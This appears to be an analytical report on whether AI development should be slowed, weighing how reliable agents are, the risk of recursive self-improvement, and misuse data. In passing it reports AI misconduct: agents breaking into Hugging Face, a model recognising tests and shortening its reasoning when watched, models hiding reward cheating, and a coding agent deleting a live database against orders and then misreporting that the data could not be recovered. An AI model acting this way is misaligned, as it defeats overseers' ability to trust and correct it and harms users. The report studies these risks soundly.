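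Another reason to expect thresholds is that the chance of failure compounds over many steps. Suppose a cyberattack takes 100 steps and fails if any one of them fails. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about one attack in 38,000. At 99% per step it completes 37% of them, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. Victims would therefore see a sudden rise in successful attacks even if the agent improved steadily. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the jump comes at a lower level of reliability.

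Misuse can also become more dangerous once models reach a certain level of capability. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, worry about engineered viruses. They write that AI models can already design working viral genomes and beat human virologists on questions about complex laboratory procedures, and that protective equipment and other defences might not be ready in time for an attack. The economist Noah Smith, who published their analysis on his blog, suggested that it might not matter much whether a suicidal individual, a doomsday cult or a rogue agent released such a virus. The two views in the dispute overlap here, because a person does the harm but needs a capable enough model to do it.

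#### Whether safety work needs more time

Pachocki sees a weakness in each of two ways that developers train a model to behave well. They can reward good behaviour during training, but then they depend on the model to apply the lesson in situations the training did not cover. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents kept to a limit against manipulating people but went on breaking into computers. Alternatively, developers can build on the decent behaviour a model picks up from human writing. But if they then train it hard enough on very difficult goals, it may learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to fit the goal. Pachocki thinks a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations is unlikely to come soon without help from more powerful AI.

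Pachocki's mention of help from more powerful AI raises a problem for supporters of a slowdown. He writes that progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI. For example, researchers could monitor a model's written reasoning only after they had built models that reason in writing. If safety research has to wait for better models, slowing the models also slows the research.

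Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose developers are 12 months from a dangerous level of capability and 20 months from a monitor that works at that level, so the monitor will be eight months late. If capability progress slows to half speed, the dangerous level is 24 months away and the monitor is ready four months early. But if half the work on the monitor depends on better models, that half takes 20 months instead of ten. The monitor then takes 30 months and is six months late, so the slowdown has gained only two months.

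Amodei's "gold mine" remark amounts to a claim that researchers have plenty to learn from existing models. He may well be right, since they have had little time to study these models, but his case for a slowdown depends on that claim.

#### Whether the evidence will come in time

Developers have mainly checked models by watching how they behave in tests and by reading their chain of thought, the written log of their reasoning. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that testers tried both methods on OpenAI's model Astra. Around half the time, Astra recognised that it was in a test, so its good behaviour there was poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, its chain of thought became much shorter. The testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released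 it anyway.

Pachocki considers Astra significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but he agrees that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading the chain of thought. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers often have to supervise. They have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing any of it down. Pachocki is hopeful about repairing chain-of-thought monitoring or combining it with tools that read a network's internal activity.

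Other researchers expect to get enough warning. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would keep AI under human control. He argues that progress has been very smooth, so no single new model gives anyone a decisive advantage and researchers can fail many times, learn and try again. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has also said that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with the models, though he signed the employees' letter of July 2026.

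The Hugging Face break-in fits either account. It was a serious failure that did little damage and alarmed the whole industry, which is how learning from mistakes should work. But learning this way requires each failure to be only a little worse than the last, with enough time between failures to fix what went wrong. Both conditions become harder to meet if AI begins to speed up its own development.

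### Recursive self-improvement and the timing

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that full recursive self-improvement, with no people involved, had not happened by June 2026. Anthropic thought it was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The company divides model development into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. AI took over much of the engineering first.

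In September 2026, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Constantin (2026) in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. But people still chose the research priorities. Fortune (2026) reported that over half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers handed to agents.

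The work that people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up research. If an AI system can do 80 days' worth of a 100-day project almost instantly, people still need 20 days for the rest, so the project goes five times faster. If the system can do 99 days' worth, the project takes one day and goes 100 times faster. Progress could therefore speed up modestly for years and then very suddenly as the last human tasks disappear. Limited computing power might prevent this, since an experiment that needs a month on a large cluster of chips still takes a month however quickly an AI system designs it.

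Fist and Khan find the evidence on research judgement less clear than the evidence on coding, though it is improving. In one Anthropic experiment, AI models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. They improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. That result also gives some hope that AI will speed up safety work. Pachocki expects it to, but doubts safety work will keep up with the fastest progress automation could bring.

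Amodei and OpenAI disagree about how much AI is already speeding up its own development. Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation was the main reason for the faster progress since the summer. OpenAI also saw its models' prediction scores improve much faster in 2026, but The Free Press Journal reports that the company attributed this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. Anthropic and OpenAI may be measuring different things, but OpenAI's account still weakens the claim that the whole industry has entered a self-improving loop.

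The dates vary too. Pachocki thinks a rush of fundamental advances in training could come "as soon as 2027". Altman's target for a true automated researcher at OpenAI is March 2028. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, made a simple forecast in which AI takes over more than 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. That is outside the three years this report counts as near-term, but progress could speed up considerably before then, which would increase the risk.

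Fist and Khan say that AI capabilities might conceivably jump every week, or even every day, by as much as hacking skill did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. They do not predict this, and they name several things that could prevent it, including a shortage of data and the difficulty of moving from problems with checkable answers to messier ones. If it happened, each safety test would be out of date before anyone finished it.

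Self-improvement also bypasses much of the protection that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from slow adoption. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model exists, without having to convince customers or regulators, so any caution about this use has to come from the companies that are racing each other. AI companies already appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them.

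### Warnings from inside the companies

Pachocki published his essay on 6 September 2026, six days before Amodei's. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards. Yet OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, because Pachocki believes that is the only way to stay among the leaders. He wants to steer the process and slow it as necessary.

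Pachocki considers defence the best argument against slowing down. AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and for a short time people can use the best available models to secure critical systems before attackers reach them. Later, society will need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents as they act. Pachocki takes this argument seriously but thinks it does not justify recklessness. In November he proposed limits, based partly on perplexity, that companies would promise not to cross until they had better ways to monitor AI. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported that Altman supported the idea.

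Pachocki also claims that misuse and misalignment will become hard to tell apart. He thinks a very capable agent trained by a criminal to do harm is likely to do something worse than the criminal intended. If he is right, it will be unclear in such cases whether bad people or bad AI are the main danger. He offers no example of a criminal's agent doing this, so it remains a prediction.

The letter that AI company employees published in July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), rests on similar reasoning. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Senior leaders also signed, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

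The employees asked only for the means to slow down later, and some of them doubted even that, although CNN's headline said they were calling for a slowdown (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. It also quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. So although the letter is good evidence that many insiders expect AI research to speed up, it is weak evidence that they agree on what to do about it.

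Jacob Coxon, who had worked on AI safety at both OpenAI and Anthropic, went much further. He resigned from Anthropic in early September, saying the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reported that Evan Hubinger, whose job is to make Anthropic's systems safe, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten.

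News of the resignation reached people who had ignored earlier warnings. Lambert, Sun and Schneider said in *ModelTalk* that the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers had shared Coxon's post, and that fear of misaligned agents had merged with public anger about data centres. This publicity doesn't make Hubinger's estimate more accurate. He knows Anthropic's systems well, but nobody has past cases from which to calculate the odds of extinction.

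### The view that a slowdown is too little

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures on AI takeover in November 2026. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals make the decisions that people make now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the lectures, in which he calls the risk of a takeover within three years high. He would put the chance of a takeover at about even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, though he says such numbers are subjective.

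Christiano's evidence comes from training, where developers reward models for high scores and models increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to hide it better. Christiano thinks the break-in at Hugging Face followed nearly the same course that an attempted takeover would. But the agents lacked the ambition to take over completely and did not treat people as obstacles. These are large differences, and his forecast depends on them disappearing as models become more capable. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, and may have to stop development along its present path.

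Mowshowitz thinks even a well-run slowdown would not be enough. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks of AI very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz calls the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". He wants companies to assess their risks and let outsiders audit the results, but he expects a company that wants to evade such rules to succeed. Requiring companies to publish risk reports does little unless someone has the power to reject a bad report.

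Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that nobody has a good plan for what happens after superintelligence arrives. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he argues that the AI companies are drifting towards letting AI systems take charge, even though most of their leaders know people don't want this. The only alternative he knows of that isn't as bad or worse is not building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further, arguing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building it would inevitably end in disaster.

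A slowdown helps only if people use the extra time, and these critics doubt that a year or two would be enough to make superintelligence safe. If they are right, a slowdown would only delay catastrophe. Their argument needs a stronger premise than Amodei's, because it assumes that safety research would fail even with the extra time, while his assumes only that the research would benefit from it. The failures of current methods support their pessimism, but are weak evidence about what researchers could do with several more years and much better tools.

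Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, and partly because he expects great benefits from AI and thinks companies can build it safely. He has promised that Anthropic would stop if it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would know when to stop. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it, which would separate Amodei's doubts about China from his view of the risk.

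Mowshowitz thinks a slowdown is too little, but he strongly endorsed the July letter because the means to slow AI down would also be useful for stopping it.

### The motives of company heads

Amodei's call for a slowdown met with understandable suspicion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and warning that its product might be dangerous also advertised how powerful it was. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asked why a few dominant Silicon Valley firms should write the rules for everyone. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that companies that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval, and that those asking for government help want protection from competitors.

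Sacks is partly right. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding how good Astra was at hacking. But a company that holds back for long loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Companies that agreed to slow down together might also break competition law, which is why Amodei has asked for an exemption.

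In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists readings of Amodei's essay that range from a marketing ploy to a plan that is nowhere near enough. He takes Amodei's worries at face value, since a reader can look for flaws in the proposal without deciding why Amodei made it. That seems right, because Anthropic would profit from rules that kept smaller companies from catching up, but agents might still be able to build an enormous botnet in 2027. Gomez also has a commercial interest, because Cohere would have to follow rules that its larger competitors had helped write.

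Companies' motives matter more when they are the only source of evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check how much of OpenAI's research its agents do, or why Anthropic's progress sped up over the summer. Some disclosures are more believable because they could help competitors. Pachocki acknowledged, for example, that publishing the perplexity figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. To check other claims, Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let them in. Mowshowitz wrote that by December the companies were still not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

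## How reliable present systems are, and whom their errors protect

The argument against a slowdown starts from the claim that present AI systems are too unreliable to be a major threat by themselves. The best-known relevant measurements are the time horizons estimated by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

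A system that can do more than three working days of a professional's job but fails half the time is hard to call either weak or dependable. Whether its failures protect anyone depends on who is using it and for what.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each one is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task. Reviewers look for attempts in which the agent got a good score by cheating, and correct the scores. METR then fits a logistic curve to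 the results, which one can write as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

A model with a 27-hour horizon may work for much less than 27 hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each task, like freelancers on their first day, so someone who knew the project well might also need much less time. Doing many short jobs does not give a model a long horizon, because a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks.

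The best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. By May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had reached about 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The November update added harder tasks. A doubling every 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth in a year, while the long-run trend METR (2026) published in January, a doubling every 196 days, means less than fourfold growth.

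Estimates of a single model's time horizon are rough. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Statistical choices also affect the estimates, but less. In a March note, METR (2026) calculated that capping task length at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10–15%, which barely affects a trend of tenfold growth each year.

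A deeper problem is that multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks taking people two minutes were hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each multiple of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this objection makes the older part of the trend less impressive and the recent part more so.

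### What success half the time leaves out

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objected in May 2026 that reliability had always been the key problem with generative AI, and that a graph based on only 50% success does not address it. METR also estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, which is much shorter. The table combines figures from Marcus, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The last column extends METR's curve to 99% success.

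| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon, if the curve holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (December 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) | About 16 hours | About 4 hours | 10 minutes |

The 99% horizons in the last column are extrapolations; nobody has measured them. METR does not publish them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The extrapolation still supports Marcus's point, since a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two days might be 99% reliable only on ten-minute tasks.

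However, the 80% horizon grew about ninefold between these two models, while the 50% horizon grew about threefold. METR changed its tasks in between and the estimates are noisy, so some of the difference may be chance. METR considers the two trends very similar and expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow them. These results show no sign that capability is growing quickly without reliability improving too.

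METR's tasks are also more forgiving than most real work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites limitations that METR itself listed: very few tasks penalise a single mistake, none involves interacting with other agents, and few require the model to use limited resources sparingly. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

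OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of real research tasks at the company that agents completed on their own. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

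Naam calculated from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an adjustment in the agents' favour for unclear instructions and faulty tools. METR's figure for Mythos Preview is four hours. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert in it can be up to ten times faster. That difference alone could reduce four hours to 24 minutes. But by October OpenAI's researchers were using newer models than Mythos Preview, and Naam estimates that the latest models' horizon on METR's tasks would be 33 times what OpenAI observed. He projected that horizon from a different index of capability, so the 33-fold figure is less certain than it looks. Even so, agents are clearly much less reliable at ordinary research work than at METR's tasks, though OpenAI's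 figures show them improving quickly on both shorter and longer tasks.

### Work that no program can score

Some work has no automatic test. In November METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving at tasks that are hard to score.

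CRUX, a project whose core team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, ran a more detailed test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had to answer each question and write its own paper. It could not look up the findings because they were not yet online. It had six days (including an extension), $3,000 of credit for using the model, and computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

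They rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, a paper about the personas of language models scored 2, and a paper about detecting when tables of data have changed in ways that could mislead a model scored 1. The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to the human authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second paper, objected that the agent had concluded that no working signal existed after trying only a few.

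More time would probably not have saved the papers, since both agents left more than half of their credit unspent. Better criticism might not have saved them either, because the AI reviewers that the agents consulted identified many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction.

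Yet the agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines, and used the web and email to get reviews. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agent, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 12 collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The collaborators were more accurate about the quality of the research, giving a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a "weak accept" or better.

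Two papers are a very small sample, and the whole study had only five runs. The graders knew an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the questions. Kapoor and Narayanan have publicly argued that AI struggles with this kind of work, so they had a view to defend, but the team released its reviews and most of its logs for others to check. In a repeat of one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

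Both models have since fallen behind the frontier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two newer models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where Hong works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. So the weakness had not disappeared by November, though Epoch's tasks differ from writing a conference paper.

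These results are good evidence against very fast recursive self-improvement in the next few months, but they are less reassuring about other dangers, such as hacking. The agents failed at judging which ideas deserved more work and when they had answered a question. Breaking into a computer requires less of that judgement, because it is usually obvious whether the break-in worked. It does require patience with faulty tools and a great deal of debugging, which the agents were good at.

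### Steps, retries and the ability to check

Small error rates compound over a long task, so an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never completes a 100-step cyberattack without retries. If it detects every failure and can try each step up to three times, its success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and it completes about 90% of such attacks. An agent that detects only half of its failures completes about one in 220, even with unlimited retries.

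*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by a group at Princeton, treats predictability, an agent's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail, as one part of reliability. It also proposes measuring consistency (whether the agent behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether it copes when conditions change) and safety (how severe the consequences of its failures are). Greater capability does not automatically bring any of these, so developers have to test for them separately. Severity is especially easy to miss. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic, and a single success rate counts both equally.

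People can also retry whole tasks. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. At a 5% success rate, 50 attempts give about a 92% chance of at least one success. A model that fails 19 times in 20 cannot do the task by METR's standard, but it is good enough for someone who can recognise a success and loses nothing from the failures.

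The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but often they are not. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, where retrying would not help, and had mixed results on the rest.

As an extreme case, suppose a model has an even chance of breaking into one system in ten and no chance against the other nine. Its average success rate is again 5%, but 50 attempts on a randomly chosen system succeed only about 10% of the time. The model's failures therefore help protect a company from an attacker targeting it specifically. They do much less to stop a criminal who will rob anyone, because 50 attempts on each of 1,000 systems would get the criminal into about 100 of them.

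A failed attempt may also end an attacker's campaign, because defenders notice it or the attacker runs out of money. The next table gives the chance of at least one success in up to 50 independent attempts when each failure has some chance of ending the campaign.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Each attempt succeeds 5% of the time | Each attempt succeeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
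| None | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 53% |
| 1 in 2 | 10% | 18% |

AI's unreliability hardly hinders attackers in the top row but seriously hinders those in the bottom row. The right-hand column shows what happens as models improve. An attacker who can retry freely gains little from a better model, because they were already likely to succeed. One who faces a 1-in-10 risk after each failure goes from a one-in-three chance of success to better than even. So better models would most help the attacks that AI's errors now hinder most.

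Many crimes belong near the top of the table. A thief can quickly test a stolen password, and a fraudster soon finds out whether a victim has paid. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes CRUX's first experiment, in which an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, when the agent could not find credentials it had stored. The team warned app stores to prepare for spam from agents, and a spammer could tolerate half the submissions failing. Making a biological weapon is nearer the bottom, because a failed step can waste weeks of work without revealing what went wrong.

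Ordinary users are often in a worse position than criminals when a model makes mistakes. Programmers can run the code a model writes to see whether it works, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a dose cannot try 50 answers and keep the right one. Errors in present systems hurt people who cannot check the answers, but hinder attackers only where failure has serious consequences for them or is hard to detect.

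The claim that AI is too unreliable to be a major threat by itself is therefore partly right. It is plausible for long operations against alert defenders, where one mistake could expose the agent. It is much weaker for tasks that an agent can easily test and repeat, and developers sometimes create those conditions themselves. By Newport's account, OpenAI was running many copies of its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in could have succeeded even if most of the copies had failed.

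### Harm from mistakes so far

Courts have the clearest record of AI failures in practice, because opposing lawyers and judges look up citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, most often nonexistent cases. By the end of 2025 it had more than 500 decisions, many involving people without lawyers. The direct penalties are often modest. In the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

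Medical harm is harder to count. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a trial in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and decided what was wrong and what to do. When language models were given the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for details that patients leave out. Still, the trial shows that a capable model can be of little help to someone who does not know what to tell it or which of its suggestions to believe.

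Actual injuries mostly come to light one at a time. In 2025, American doctors described a man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not establish exactly what answers he had received.

Agents can do damage without anyone acting on their advice. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit when the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told it to make no changes, so the case borders on misalignment. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. The same month, Google's Gemini coding agent lost a user's files when it tried to move them into a folder it had failed to create.

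Cases like these prove that failure in use does real harm, and they help to show how. We can't tell from them how often it happens, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right, or how many databases agents changed safely. A rising count of invented citations could mean that models invent more of them, that more people use the models, or that judges have become more suspicious. In the formula N × p × D × s, the count doesn't separate the number of uses, the error rate and the share of errors that people catch.

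The record also over-represents mistakes that are easy to notice. Anyone can look up a cited court case and find that it does not exist, but a patient who puts off seeing a doctor because a chatbot reassured them may never learn that the advice was bad. Some of the harm would have happened without AI, since people also misread their symptoms and delete databases on their own. Researchers need comparisons like the one in the Oxford trial to find out how much harm AI adds, but such comparisons are rare outside medicine.

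These gaps also make it hard to test the claim that most serious harm from AI now comes from people who intend it. Victims of fraud can usually say how much money they lost, but many victims of bad advice do not know they were harmed. Malicious people may well do more damage than mistakes, but nobody can establish that by comparing the numbers of reported crimes and accidents.

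## How much AI adds to what malicious people can do

The case against a slowdown depends less on how much harm malicious people do than on whether better AI helps them do more. The quantity to measure is therefore uplift. For one kind of attempt,

uplift = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is the chance of success with AI and p₀ is the chance without it. People without AI still have search engines, books, videos and accomplices, so p₀ is rarely zero.

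Suppose 1,000 people try to do something difficult and harmful, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding without AI. On average, one of them succeeds. If AI raises the chance to 0.3%, three succeed on average. This uplift of 0.2 percentage points triples the risk, but it is equally accurate to say that 997 people still fail. How much the two extra successes matter depends on the harm each one does, since two more epidemics would be far worse for a country than two more stolen cars.

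AI can also make more people willing to try. Suppose that without AI, 1,000 people would try and one would succeed on average. If AI tripled each person's odds and 2,000 people tried, six would succeed on average. Two of the five extra successes would come from better odds for the original 1,000 people, and three from people who would not otherwise have tried. An experiment that asks volunteers to attempt a task can detect the improvement in odds but not the increase in how many people try.

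A count of AI-assisted crimes includes crimes that would have happened without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift. Police might find that all three successful criminals in the first example used AI, and record three AI-assisted crimes, although one would have happened anyway. If thousands of fraudsters use a chatbot only to correct their spelling, the count runs into thousands while the uplift is close to zero. The count also rises when people look harder for cases, as with invented court citations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024, a number that partly reflects how good OpenAI is at finding them.

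To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have AI with similar people who don't. They have done this most carefully in biology, where the attacks they fear have not happened. They have made almost no such comparisons for fraud, which already has many victims.

### Fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That was about 2% of the 1,008,597 complaints the centre received that year and 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. By comparison, people lost $3 billion to business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier, according to the centre's brochure.

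The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $21,000 in complaints overall. Much of the difference probably comes from the type of fraud rather than from AI making fraud more profitable. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. That is 71%, compared with 41% of losses from all online crime.

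The FBI said its AI figures could be too low, but they still suggest a rough limit on how much of the recent growth in fraud came from AI that victims noticed. Total losses rose 26% in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. Even if AI caused all the losses linked to it, and there were no such losses the year before, they would explain only about a fifth of the increase. The rest had other causes or involved AI that victims didn't notice.

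AI's main contribution to fraud may be cheap labour. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a company in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages. If a human worker could send 1,000 a day, matching that would have taken about 170 people working every day.

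The company's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, so little in any one conversation revealed the fraud. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. Slower progress at the frontier would not have stopped the scheme, since older models can also hold a flirtatious conversation. But the company still had to hire real people to make live video calls, which reassured suspicious users. Better video tools could remove that expense, so capability still has some effect.

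### Sexual deepfakes

Anyone with a suitable image tool can already make a fake sexual picture of someone they know. If the tool works 95% of the time, a better one can raise an offender's chance of success by at most five percentage points. This limit is the main reason that crude deepfakes add little to the case for a slowdown.

The best official counts concern child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to remove it, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The growth was in videos, which rose from 13 to 3,440, as The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reported. Almost two-thirds of the videos were in the most extreme category under UK law. Many showed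 recognisable real children, according to the charity's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026).

If the total of 8,029 includes all the videos, analysts found about a third fewer AI still images than in 2024. Offenders are very unlikely to have lost interest in making them, but they may have switched to video, or analysts may have spent their time differently. Either way, the totals are a poor guide to how much abuse AI adds.

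The jump in videos probably happened because video tools became good and cheap enough for ordinary offenders to use, as image tools had earlier. So capability mattered mainly until the tools reached that level. More capable tools could make the videos longer or more convincing, but the children in them are already victims. Offenders who have the tools now will keep them whether or not developers slow down, and slowing work on frontier language models would be an especially indirect way to reduce this harm.

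### Influence campaigns

Propagandists can also produce more with AI, but they still have to find an audience. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russians ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they worked for. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under their names. The Iranians' AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

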